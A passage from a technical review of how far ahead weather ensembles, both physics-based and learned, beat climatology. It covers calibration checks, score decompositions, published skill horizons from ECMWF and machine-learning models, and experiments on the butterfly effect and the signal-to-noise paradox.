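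**Stale climatology** comes from a period that doesn't represent present conditions. In the last column of the table, we assume that the normal temperature has risen by half a standard deviation since the middle of the baseline period, and that the model's forecasts account for the rise. A forecaster who knew the new normal but nothing about today's weather would then have a skill of 0.11 at every lead time, so with a tolerance of 0.05 her horizon would be infinite.

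In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) tested a learned model that forecasts weekly weather up to six weeks ahead. They scored its probabilities for five categories, from the coldest fifth of past weeks to the warmest. They used 2004–2023 to define the categories and tested forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025. Their baseline gives each category a 20% chance. After half a standard deviation of warming, about 37% of weeks would fall in the old warmest fifth and 9% in the coldest, so a model could beat the baseline just by giving the warm categories higher probabilities. To guard against this, Dong and Mengaldo removed a linear trend from the temperature forecasts and another from the temperature observations before they set the category boundaries.

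The remaining skill was small. On a version of the score corrected for ensemble size, their model's score fell from 0.079 in week 3 to 0.043 in week 6, and that of ECMWF's ensemble fell from 0.092 to 0.031. With scores this low, even a few hundredths of false skill from warming could determine the estimated horizon.

Removing a trend can add error, because the forecaster has to estimate the trend. In their main results, Dong and Mengaldo did not remove trends from rainfall or air pressure. When they removed those trends too, the comparison shifted in favour of their model, mainly because ECMWF's scores fell. They attributed this to noise in the estimated rainfall trend and did not rely on the result. A gentler method is to build the climatology mostly from recent years. *Probabilistic Transformers* draws 200 weather sequences from the previous 50 years, all starting within three days of the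 forecast's calendar date, and favours the recent ones.

### Checking calibration at each lead time

Forecasters use three common checks of calibration:

- A *rank histogram* of where the truth falls among the sorted members should be flat. Too many outcomes outside all the members suggest that the ensemble is too narrow, and a slope suggests a bias.
- The *probability integral transform* (PIT) does the same for a full distribution. It is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
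- A *reliability diagram* applies to events. Forecasters group the cases by forecast probability and plot how often the event happened in each group. For calibrated forecasts the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

Forecasters need to make these checks separately at each lead time, because errors at different lead times can cancel. In the autoregressive example, the correct standard deviation is 0.44 at step 1 and 0.99 at step 20. Suppose a model has the right mean but uses 0.77 at both steps. Its 90% intervals would contain more than 99% of outcomes at step 1 and only 80% at step 20, but their pooled coverage over the two steps would be almost exactly 90%.

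A flat PIT histogram at a single lead time isn't enough either. Suppose a one-step forecast multiplies today's value by −0.9 instead of 0.9, and the modellers widen its standard deviation from 0.44 to 1.85 to match its large errors. The histogram is then flat, but the forecast's skill against climatology is −0.85. A reliability diagram for the event "above normal" would reveal the sign error because its points would slope downwards.

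*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of calibration conditions. The strongest is *auto-calibration*, which requires that, among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Checking whether the probability integral transform (PIT) histogram is flat tests a weaker condition.

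Climatology meets even the strongest calibration condition. If it is up to date, its PIT histogram is flat and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. It passes equally well one day or one year ahead, even though it gives the same forecast for dangerous and ordinary days. The correct autoregressive forecast also passes every check at step 1,000, when today's value has practically no influence on it.

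### Reliability, resolution and the end of the horizon

A score can be split into parts that separate calibration from information. Take all the cases with forecast probability p, and let q be the share of them in which the event happened and r the overall share. The average Brier score then equals

average of (p − q)² − average of (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first term, *reliability*, is the penalty for miscalibration, so smaller is better. The second, *resolution*, is large when the event's frequency differs a lot from one forecast to another. The last, *uncertainty*, is climatology's own score. Skill against climatology is therefore resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty.

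Suppose again that power cuts happen on 10% of days. A model gives a 35% chance on a quarter of days and 5% on the rest, at every lead time. The uncertainty term is 0.09, and the other terms depend on what follows each forecast:

| Lead time | Power cuts after "35%" | Power cuts after "5%" | Reliability | Resolution | Skill | Skill after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
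| Medium | 20% | 6.7% | 0.0058 | 0.0033 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Long | 10% | 10% | 0.0175 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |

At the medium lead time, the model scores worse than climatology, but power cuts are still three times as common after a 35% forecast as after a 5% forecast. Recalibrating these forecasts to 20% and 6.7% would restore positive skill. At the long lead time, the forecasts no longer separate risky days from safe ones, so recalibration can only make them match climatology.

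A model's forecasts can therefore beat climatology only until they lose resolution, even if they are recalibrated. Without recalibration, miscalibrated forecasts lose their skill earlier, when the reliability term grows as large as the resolution term. For a calibrated forecast, the two limits coincide. A verifier that takes probabilities directly from a world model faces the earlier limit unless someone has recalibrated them.

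The CRPS splits in the same way. Arnold and colleagues show that in their theoretical split, which is based on auto-calibration, resolution is zero exactly when the distribution of outcomes given the forecast is the same as climatology.

Estimating the terms from data is harder. Two 52-member ensemble forecasts are unlikely to be identical, so grouping only identical forecasts leaves one outcome in each group, and the "recalibrated" forecast is always perfect. Grouping similar forecasts avoids this, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) warns that the results are unstable because they depend on how the forecaster chooses the groups. Both papers instead use *isotonic regression*, which fits recalibrated forecasts to the outcomes so that a higher original forecast never gets a lower recalibrated value.

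Arnold and colleagues compared several methods of estimating miscalibration on one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport. The ensemble scored 0.75 and climatology scored 1.21, so the ensemble's skill relative to climatology was 0.38. The estimated miscalibration was 0.34 with isotonic regression but between 0.08 and 0.18 with three older methods, so the estimated resolution ranges from 0.54 to 0.80.

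Isotonic regression also cannot produce a negative estimate of resolution. If a forecaster fits and scores the recalibration on the same data, chance patterns will usually make the estimate slightly positive, even for forecasts that contain no information. To find the lead time at which resolution reaches zero, the forecaster has to fit the recalibration on one set of past forecasts and score it on another.

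## Forecast records: where weather ensembles stop beating climatology

In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) made the first systematic measurement of how far ahead a weather ensemble beats climatology. They applied the same score and test to a year of ECMWF ensemble forecasts, for several quantities, regions and scales. Earlier studies had used different fields and scores for different phenomena, which made their results hard to compare.

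### Measuring the horizon at ECMWF

The forecasts started on 107 dates, the Mondays and Thursdays from 2 July 2012 to 8 July 2013. Each had 51 members and ran for 32 days.

Buizza and Leutbecher first removed the model's bias, or average error. They estimated it from *reforecasts*, which ECMWF makes by regularly rerunning its current model from past dates. For each start date, they took the five-member reforecasts from the five surrounding weeks in each of the previous 20 years, which gave 500 past forecasts. They averaged the errors of these forecasts for each place and lead time, and subtracted the result from all 51 members of the ensemble being tested. The correction used only earlier years, as a backtest requires.

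The baseline was a climatological ensemble built from the same dates. Five weeks in each of 20 years gave 100 starting points, and the actual weather over the 32 days after each one formed one member. The baseline therefore included the normal seasonal change over those 32 days.

They then computed the CRPS of both ensembles at every grid point and averaged it over a region and over the 107 dates. The horizon was the lead time at which the forecast's advantage stopped being significant at the 99% level. Forecasts that start three or four days apart cover much of the same weather, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, and the test allowed for this correlation.

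### Horizons of two to four weeks

The main result was a horizon of 16 to 23 days for conditions at a given instant and grid point, though a few quantities fall outside that range. The height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly 5.5 km up, is a standard test quantity because it traces the large-scale flow. Outside the tropics, its horizon was 19 days in the southern hemisphere and 22 in the northern, although another passage in the paper gives the northern figure as 21.

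The table shows how the horizon, in days, changed when Buizza and Leutbecher smoothed away features smaller than about 3,000 km, averaged over eight days, or did both. The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 km up and the 200 hPa level about 12 km.

| Quantity and region | Instantaneous | Smoothed in space | 8-day average | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, north | 21 or 22 | 23 | 26 | over 28 |
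| 500 hPa height, south | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| 850 hPa temperature, north | 23 | over 32 | over 28 | over 28 |
| 850 hPa temperature, south | 16.5 | 23 | 25 | over 28 |
| 850 hPa west–east wind, north | 17 | 27.5 | 23 | over 28 |
| 850 hPa west–east wind, south | 15.5 | 19.5 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 200 hPa temperature, tropics | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Entries marked "over" mean that the forecasts still had skill at their longest lead time. For eight-day averages, that limit is 28 days because lead time is measured to the middle of the averaging window, and a window centred on day 28 extends to day 32.

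Across all the quantities and regions, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Part of that gain could be an artefact, since half of every window lies at shorter lead times, where forecasts are better. Buizza and Leutbecher checked this by comparing the score of the averaged forecast with the average of the daily scores over the same window. The averaged forecast did significantly better, so averaging had also removed some unpredictable detail.

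Forecasts at the longer horizons help only users who need an average. An overloaded power line can fail within hours, so a grid operator needs to know which afternoon will be the hottest. A skilful forecast of mean temperature for days 22 to 30 doesn't provide that.

They also scored a single forecast from the ensemble by its root-mean-square error. Its horizon for the 500 hPa height was 17 days in the north, close to the 16.8 days that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 from a simplified model, though Buizza and Leutbecher call the agreement fortuitous. In the south it was 21.5 days, longer than the full ensemble's 19. This is probably because they compared the single forecast with one randomly chosen past sequence, which is much easier to beat than the whole climatological distribution.

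### What changed the measured horizon

Bias correction mattered most in the tropics. Without it, the horizon for temperature at 850 hPa fell from 22 days to 12.5 for instantaneous values and from over 28 days to 6.5 for eight-day averages. Averaging cancels much of the random error but not a constant bias, so an uncorrected bias shortens the horizon more for averages. In the southern hemisphere, the horizon for instantaneous temperature was 16.5 days with or without the correction.

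The number of start dates also affected the horizon. To compare seasons, Buizza and Leutbecher repeated the analysis with 28 dates instead of 107. With 28 dates spread over the whole year, the horizon for the 500 hPa height dropped to 18.5 days in the north and 16.5 in the south. The model and the year were the same, but with about a quarter of the data, the forecast needs about twice the advantage to pass the test.

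This effect at least errs on the side of caution, because the model must be shown to beat the baseline. In a test for miscalibration, the starting assumption is instead that the forecasts are reliable, so a small sample makes a faulty model more likely to pass.

With 28 dates per season, the northern horizon was 18.5 days in winter and 16 in summer, and the southern horizon was 14 days in winter and 19.5 in summer. Buizza and Leutbecher warn against generalising from so few cases in a single year. But if differences of this size are real, a grid operator who uses the annual figure will trust the model for too long in one season and too briefly in another.

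Their test also has no minimum for useful skill, and they accept that few users might be able to exploit the tiny advantage left near the horizon. They add that warming since the baseline period could lengthen the horizon.

A measured horizon applies to the version of the model that was tested. By November 2013, four months after the last forecast in the study, ECMWF had raised the number of vertical levels from 62 to 91 and begun to couple the ocean to the atmosphere from the first day of the forecast instead of the tenth. Over several years, such changes can lengthen the horizon. Buizza and Leutbecher cite earlier work on the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain and wind that moves slowly eastward. ECMWF's forecasts of it were skilful to about 27 days in 2013 and had improved by about a day per year since 2004.

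### Learned ensembles at longer lead times

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* applies a similar analysis to GEM-2, a learned ensemble from the forecasting company Salient. GEM-2 forecasts up to 126 days ahead. The developers scored its forecasts from October 2020 to June 2025, using 200 members for both the forecast and the climatology.

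The ensemble's skill fell quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. The developers attribute the fast decline to individual storms and fronts, whose positions the ensemble can no longer predict after about ten days. The slow decline comes from features such as sea-surface temperature and soil moisture, which change over weeks or months. Forecasts of daily rainfall and wind lost their skill after roughly 30 to 40 days. Forecasts of seven-day averages lost theirs after 40 to 50 days for rainfall and 50 to 60 for wind. Near-surface temperature forecasts kept some skill almost to the end of the forecast range, and skill for 500 hPa height stayed above zero throughout the period the developers plotted.

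These horizons are much longer than ECMWF's in 2015, but the two sets are not directly comparable. GEM-2's developers set the horizon at the point where skill crosses zero, which comes later than the point where a 99% test fails. They mostly examined different variables, and warming since the early years of their 50-year baseline could account for some of the temperature skill. However, they date each average from the first day of the window rather than the middle, which shortens a weekly horizon by about three days. They describe their figures as indicative rather than sharp limits.

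The same analysis gives evidence that physics-based ensembles can become worse than climatology. GEFS, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's ensemble, typically lost its skill for surface quantities after one to two weeks, and its scores then often fell well below zero. For minimum temperature, rainfall and wind averaged over longer windows, skill was often negative even one week ahead.

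However, the developers scored GEFS in its operational configuration, and the tropical temperatures in the ECMWF study show how much a correction can change the results. In a larger test, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) scored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on weekly forecasts from 2016 to 2024, for week 3 (days 19 to 25) and week 4 (days 26 to 32). They used the ranked probability skill score, which resembles CRPS skill but divides outcomes into a few categories, in this case five equally likely ones.

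The raw forecasts of temperature and pressure scored below climatology. ECMWF's standard correction compares each forecast with the model's own past forecasts instead of past observations. If the model always runs two degrees too warm, so do its past forecasts, and the error cancels out. The correction raised skill to 0.07–0.10 for temperature and 0.06–0.11 for pressure. The same runs therefore have a horizon shorter than three weeks without the correction and longer than four weeks with it, although the correction is applied after the forecast and takes little compute.

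The standard correction doesn't always help, and for rainfall it cut the skill from 0.023 to almost nothing. Guan and colleagues developed a learned correction that also uses recent observations, and retrained it each day on only the data that would have been available by then. It roughly tripled the skill of the raw rainfall forecasts and improved temperature and pressure forecasts more than the standard correction did. A harm bound would have to specify the whole forecasting procedure, including any correction, because changing one part can move the horizon by weeks.

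### Weeks 3 to 6

Two learned models from 2026 target the range where ordinary weather models lose skill. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's model, which advances one day at a time, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps and has fewer chances to accumulate errors. ECMWF's learned medium-range ensemble advances six hours at a time on a finer grid, and it developed strong biases when run into weeks 3 and 4.

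Schloer and colleagues withheld 2007 to 2011 from training and tested ten-member AIFS-SUBS forecasts on those years. From week 3 onwards, the model mostly matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although it was notably worse for some tropical quantities in weeks 5 and 6. This comparison doesn't give a skill horizon, because two models can match while both are worse than climatology.

The AIFS-SUBS paper does set a threshold for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and observation. AIFS-SUBS stayed above it for 33 days in the part of the index that tracks tropical cloud, and the physics-based ensemble for 25. The paper cautions that five years contain few independent episodes. The test years also lie between two blocks of training data, 1979–2006 and 2012–2024, so the model could have learned about climate trends from both sides of the test period.

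ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition, avoids that problem because entrants submit global forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 before the weather happens. Over 29 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026, a version of AIFS-SUBS had about the same average skill as the physics-based ensemble. That record is short and covers only about half of the year.

The other model is S2S-JEPA, whose temperature scores appeared above as an example of removing a warming trend. Dong and Mengaldo trained it to predict a compressed description of the next week's weather instead of the weather map itself, so that it could ignore unpredictable detail. They compared it with ECMWF's 101-member ensemble on 102 start dates. The table gives their ranked probability skill scores, corrected for ensemble size:

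| Weekly quantity | Model | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | ECMWF | 0.092 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Temperature | S2S-JEPA | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Pressure | ECMWF | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Pressure | S2S-JEPA | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Rainfall | ECMWF | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Rainfall | S2S-JEPA | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

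Every score is still positive in week 6, so with a tolerance of zero, the test ended before either model reached its horizon. If a user requires a skill of at least 0.05, S2S-JEPA has the longer horizon for temperature (week 4, versus week 3 for ECMWF) and ECMWF has the longer horizon for pressure (week 5, versus week 4 for S2S-JEPA). Neither model meets that standard for rainfall, even in week 3.

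Rainfall also shows how unstable a horizon can be when skill is this low. In Dong and Mengaldo's test, which ran from December 2023 to November 2025, ECMWF's corrected rainfall forecasts had a week-3 skill of 0.048. Guan and colleagues found almost none over 2016 to 2024. They also report that in the autumn 2025 season of the AI Weather Quest, the corrected rainfall forecasts from each of the six participating weather agencies scored below climatology, although a combination of the six scored above it. The years and scoring details differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they leave open whether the rainfall horizon falls before or after week 3.

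Dong and Mengaldo also trained a second network with the same design and data as S2S-JEPA, but had it predict the weather fields directly. In week 1, the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies, averaged over the three quantities, was 0.623 for this network and 0.609 for S2S-JEPA. By week 3 S2S-JEPA was ahead, with 0.271 against 0.194, and by week 6 the correlations were 0.219 and 0.120. Choosing a model for long forecasts by its week 1 skill alone would therefore have favored the worse one.

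### Measured spread-error ratios

The records so far measure skill against observations. Developers also publish spread-error ratios, for which the ideal value is 1.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, added randomness to Aardvark Weather, a learned system that forecasts directly from raw observations. They added noise to the part that turns observations into a starting state, and used dropout, which randomly switches off connections, in the part that moves the forecast forward. Seven versions of each part made a 49-member ensemble. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, combined dropout with three small, separately trained networks to produce 51 members.

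| Ensemble | Quantity | Lead time | Spread-error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark ensemble | Average of six variables on a global grid | Start | 0.60 |
| | | Day 1 | 1.03 |
| | | Day 5 | 0.95 |
| | | Day 10 | 0.93 |
| Aardvark ensemble | Temperature at weather stations | Range up to day 10 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Aardvark ensemble | Wind speed at weather stations | Range up to day 10 | 0.80–0.97 |
| ECMWF ensemble | Same six variables on a global grid | Day 1 | 1.24 |
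| Sonny-ENS | Average of seven variables on a global grid | Average of days 1 to 10 | 0.99 |

By this measure, the Aardvark ensemble was much better calibrated than ECMWF's on day 1. Yet its CRPS was 71% worse that day and 9% to 17% worse on day 10. Its spread roughly matched its errors, but both were larger than ECMWF's. We therefore can't use a spread-to-error ratio near 1 to set how far ahead a forecast can be trusted.

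Sonny-ENS had both a good ratio and good skill. In 2022 its average CRPS over days 1 to 10 was 8.3% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Some of its short-range advantage came from starting with the same reconstruction of past weather that Cheon used to score it, whereas ECMWF's forecasts started from the analyses available at the time. When Sonny-ENS also started from such an analysis, its day-1 CRPS was 9% to 14% worse, but the difference was under 1.5% after day 10.

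Almeida and colleagues also tested how the spread responds to missing data by withholding the most influential source of observations, a satellite instrument that measures infrared radiation. The variance from the observation noise rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days. But that noise supplied only 13% of the total variance on day 1 and 4% by day 10, so the total changed by between −3% and +4%. A user who watched only the total spread would hardly have noticed the loss.

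All these ratios describe errors at individual points, and an ensemble can be calibrated at every point but badly miscalibrated for their average. Suppose the ratio of spread to error is exactly 1 at each of 10,000 grid points, and the members' departures from the ensemble mean have an average correlation of 0.09 between points, while the real errors have a correlation of only 0.01. Averaging over the grid then reduces the spread to about 0.30 of its value at a point and the error to about 0.10, so the ratio for the average is about 3. An ensemble built by perturbing a network's weights could behave this way if some members are slightly warmer than the ensemble mean everywhere. If the two correlations were swapped, the ratio would be about a third, and the ensemble would be badly overconfident about the average.

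An operator who needs to predict a region's total electricity demand therefore has to check the spread of the total, even if the model has passed every test for individual towns.

### From a hemisphere to one place and one day

The ECMWF horizons are averages over a hemisphere and a year, and the horizon at a single place can be very different. Surface soil temperature at the French station in Wesselkamp and colleagues' land-surface test had an average horizon of 6 hours, compared with 23 days for air temperature 1.5 km up across the northern hemisphere. The models and quantities also differ, so location explains only part of the gap, but a hemispheric figure is a poor guide to conditions at one substation.

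The skill of learned models also varies by region. In the live competition, AIFS-SUBS beat climatology over most of the globe in week 3, but its temperature forecasts did worse than climatology in parts of the deep tropics, and its rainfall forecasts did worse in scattered areas of land. Someone in one of those areas would be better off using climatology, even though the global score at that lead time is positive.

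Two systems with similar average skill can also give very different forecasts on a particular day. In January 2009 the ring of strong winds high above the Arctic broke down, an event that can bring cold weather to northern Europe in the following weeks. Schloer and colleagues compared forecasts that started on 13 January, and found that half of the AIFS-SUBS members predicted the breakdown, while none of the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. Over the five test years, the two systems had about the same average skill for the northern stratosphere from the second week onwards. One event can't establish which system is better.

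## Controlled experiments: when ensemble spread gives the wrong horizon

Experiments that control the source of error show that a model's potential horizon, the time at which its runs drift apart, can underestimate or overestimate how far ahead the model can forecast. If the runs drift apart by day 15, later forecasts can still be useful. If they stay together until day 30, real forecasts may not reach that far even with better observations.

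### Perfect-model experiments and Lorenz's finite limit

The potential horizon comes from a *perfect-model experiment*, in which one run of a model serves as the truth for the others. In the experiments below, the other runs start from slightly different states, so the starting state is the only source of error.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to an experiment of this kind. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, which suggested that limit. In later experiments with models fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

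The amount by which better observations extend the horizon depends on whether small errors grow faster than large ones. If errors of every size double once a day, halving the starting error always adds one day, and the horizon has no upper limit. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is different because it contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, two days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. Each finer level of observation then adds half as much time as the one before, and the total never reaches eight days. Meteorologists call this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to the starting state. In a perfect-model experiment, it shows up as faster initial growth for smaller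 perturbations.

### Learned models lack the butterfly effect

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026) looked for this pattern in physics-based and learned models. They measured spread as the variance of the winds across ensemble members, and made the starting perturbations up to 1,000 times smaller. In two physics-based models, the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which cancelled much of the benefit of starting closer together. In the learned models, spread grew exponentially at the same rate whatever the size of the perturbation. These models are still chaotic, but they lack the finite limit on predictability that Lorenz described.

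A potential horizon from such a model depends heavily on the perturbation the user chooses. In a perfect-model experiment with GraphCast, a learned weather model, Vonich and Hakim found that errors doubled about once a day from day 3 onwards. If errors of every size grow at that rate, starting the runs 1,000 times closer together adds about 10 days to the potential horizon, and a million times closer adds about 20, without improving forecasts of the real weather.

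To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained networks with the same design and loss function on different parts of the data. Some networks received all the variables and others only the slow ones, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the equation solver.

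The table shows how quickly very small errors grow in the slow variables. The rates are per unit of model time, and the doubling times are in days, using the usual conversion of five days per unit.

| System | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, every step | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, every step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
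| Network trained on slow variables, every tenth step | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The last network has a growth rate about eight times too small, yet it predicts the slow variables better than the network trained on all variables at every step, which reproduces the true growth rate. After the equivalent of 4.5 days, its error was about one-seventh as large. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without having to track the fast variables, whose errors would soon spread. They call removing fast or small-scale detail *coarse-graining*, and the data used to train weather models are always coarse-grained to some degree.

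The sevenfold difference is between two networks, so it doesn't mean that the coarse network predicts better than the true equations. Part of the difference could also come from a harder learning task rather than faster error growth, because networks that predicted all 264 variables made larger errors even in a single step. With the shortest time step, their average error in the slow variables was 0.038, compared with 0.0056 for the network given only those variables.

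The researchers also trained networks to predict the past, which should be practically impossible. Processes such as friction damp small disturbances as time runs forward, so running time backward amplifies them, and the Lorenz equations blow up almost at once when solved in reverse. But a network trained on real weather stayed skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The backward predictions of a network trained on the complete Lorenz data did blow up. This is further evidence that weather models trained on coarse data have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, and that their ensembles spread at the rate of that smoother system.

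### Shorter time steps in Pangu-Weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, a learned model whose developers released four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each version repeatedly on its own output without retraining it. With 24-hour steps, small perturbations grew slowly and at a rate that did not depend on their size. With 1-hour steps, they grew quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones, much as in a physics-based model. But with 1-hour steps, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal in the 500 hPa height fell to 0.6, the conventional limit of useful skill, after only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days with 24-hour steps.

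It is unclear how much of the new growth is a real butterfly effect, and the researchers don't claim that it is. The 1-hour version can become unstable near the poles, so they left those regions out of the main comparison of spread. At the smallest scales, the 1-hour version's spread eventually exceeded the level at which real errors would saturate. Rounding errors in graphics processors can also look like rapid growth, but the researchers controlled for this by running every experiment at the same numerical precision.

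The 1-hour version may also have lost skill simply because it has many more chances to accumulate errors. It takes 216 steps to make a nine-day forecast, while the 24-hour version takes 9. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, found a similar pattern in a much simpler network, which forecast better and further ahead when he trained it to jump straight to the target time than when it advanced hour by hour. The Lorenz 96 experiment is therefore cleaner evidence that coarse-graining removes the butterfly effect. Pangu-Weather still shows that more realistic spread can come with much worse forecasts.

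### Physically realistic spread and spread that matches error

An ensemble's spread can match the size of the model's forecast errors without growing the way errors grow in the real atmosphere, and the reverse is also possible. Sonny-ENS, for example, had a spread-error ratio close to 1, but its spread came from dropout and several networks, neither of which imitates how a small observation error spreads through the atmosphere.

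*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days with 50-member forecasts from each of four learned models designed to produce ensembles. For wind patterns with wavelengths of about 4,000 km or more, three models started with too little spread but matched ECMWF's within about 12 hours, and the fourth matched it from the start. Spread in all four then grew at about the same rate as in ECMWF's ensemble.

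At wavelengths of about 400 km, NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of ECMWF's spread. Its spread should have grown rapidly, but it shrank for a few hours and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. However, they used only one start date, and only NeuralGCM-ENS could have shown that growth at this scale, because the other three models started with about as much spread as they could have.

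This also explains why a learned model's failure to reproduce the butterfly effect can have little effect on its everyday forecasts. Present-day uncertainty about small-scale weather is already so large at the start of a forecast that its early growth ends almost immediately. A learned ensemble that starts with the right spread at larger scales can still match the later errors.

Physical realism matters more when someone uses the model to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the grid engineers want to know whether doubling the number of weather sensors would extend their 10-day horizon. They could represent the better data by shrinking the starting perturbations in a learned model. But they would probably overestimate the benefit, even if the model's spread matches its errors perfectly today.

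### Starting states chosen with hindsight

A perfect-model experiment measures how quickly a small change in the starting state pulls two runs apart. Vonich and Hakim instead searched for small changes that would make a run follow the weather that actually happened. They started GraphCast from a reconstruction of the real atmosphere and ran it for two days. They calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the forecast error, then adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce that error. After up to 100 rounds, they extended the period by three days and continued.

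They did this for 732 start times in 2020, with periods of up to 14 days. The adjustments cut the squared error at day 10 by 86% on average and at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they repeated the search with higher numerical precision and periods of up to 32 days. In those forecasts, the correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained detectably better than in the unadjusted forecasts until day 33.

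These figures aren't a usable prediction horizon, because the search used the weather that the forecasts were later scored against. The search therefore had up to a month of observations that no forecaster has on the start date. In the 14-day searches, which used observations only up to day 14, errors began to grow at about their normal rate after that day, and the advantage over the unadjusted forecasts disappeared near day 30. A forecaster who already knew the weather up to day 14 could have started a new forecast from there.

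Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody can yet find such starting states in real time, and their results suggest that doing so would be difficult. The adjustments for one day were little use for later days, because they stopped correlating with later adjustments within about a day and a half. Applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Longer periods also required finer adjustments. They limited their main search to 14 days because about seven significant digits were becoming too few, and weather instruments are far less precise than that.

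They still regard the result as evidence about the atmosphere. They argue that if small-scale errors destroyed large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should let a model follow the real weather for a month. Small-scale errors may therefore affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the missing butterfly effect in learned models might not be a defect.

The main objection is that the search may have compensated for GraphCast's own errors instead of correcting the starting state. A chaotic model greatly amplifies small changes, so the search has a lot of control over the later forecast. In the extreme case, the adjustment would resemble an *adversarial example*, a tiny change to an input that exploits a quirk of one network. However, Vonich and Hakim point out that the average adjustment strengthens the tropical circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak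 in the reconstruction.

The adjusted states also reduced error in Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, on day 4, when the reduction in GraphCast was 62%. This suggests that the search corrected some real errors in the starting state. Some of the gap between the models comes from the transfer itself, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input times and has no input for vertical wind. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of adjustments that only compensated for GraphCast's own errors. It shows that GraphCast can follow large-scale weather for about a month from some starting states, but not that the atmosphere itself is predictable for that long.

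### The signal-to-noise paradox

Spread can also make the horizon look too short. In some long-range forecasts, the ensemble mean correlates better with the observations than with the ensemble's members, so reality looks more predictable than the model. Climate scientists call this the *signal-to-noise paradox*. They measure it with the *ratio of predictable components*, which is the correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations divided by the correlation between the ensemble mean and a member left out of that mean. The ratio is 1 in a reliable ensemble.

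For example, suppose the real outcome has a variance of 1, of which 0.25 comes from a predictable signal. Each ensemble member also has a variance of 1, but the model responds to the signal at only half strength, so the signal contributes just 0.0625 of each member's variance. The mean of a large ensemble then has a correlation of 0.5 with reality and 0.25 with a single member, a ratio of 2. The skill score is 0.06 when estimated from spread alone but 0.19 when measured against observations, and doubling the ensemble mean would raise the measured score to 0.25. The spread-error ratio is 1.07, close enough to 1 that a forecaster might not notice the problem.

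Researchers have reported the paradox most often for the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure between Iceland and the subtropical Atlantic that affects winter weather across Europe. Roberts and Vitart (2026), in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts*, tested it with 100-member forecasts from 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020. For daily values, the ensemble mean's correlation with the observations rose from about 0.40 at day 20 to 0.46 at day 30, while its correlation with left-out members fell from 0.38 to 0.27. The ratio of the first correlation to the second was above 1 at every lead time after day 15. When they used ensemble members in place of the observations, the ratio stayed above 1 throughout that period only about 2% of the time.

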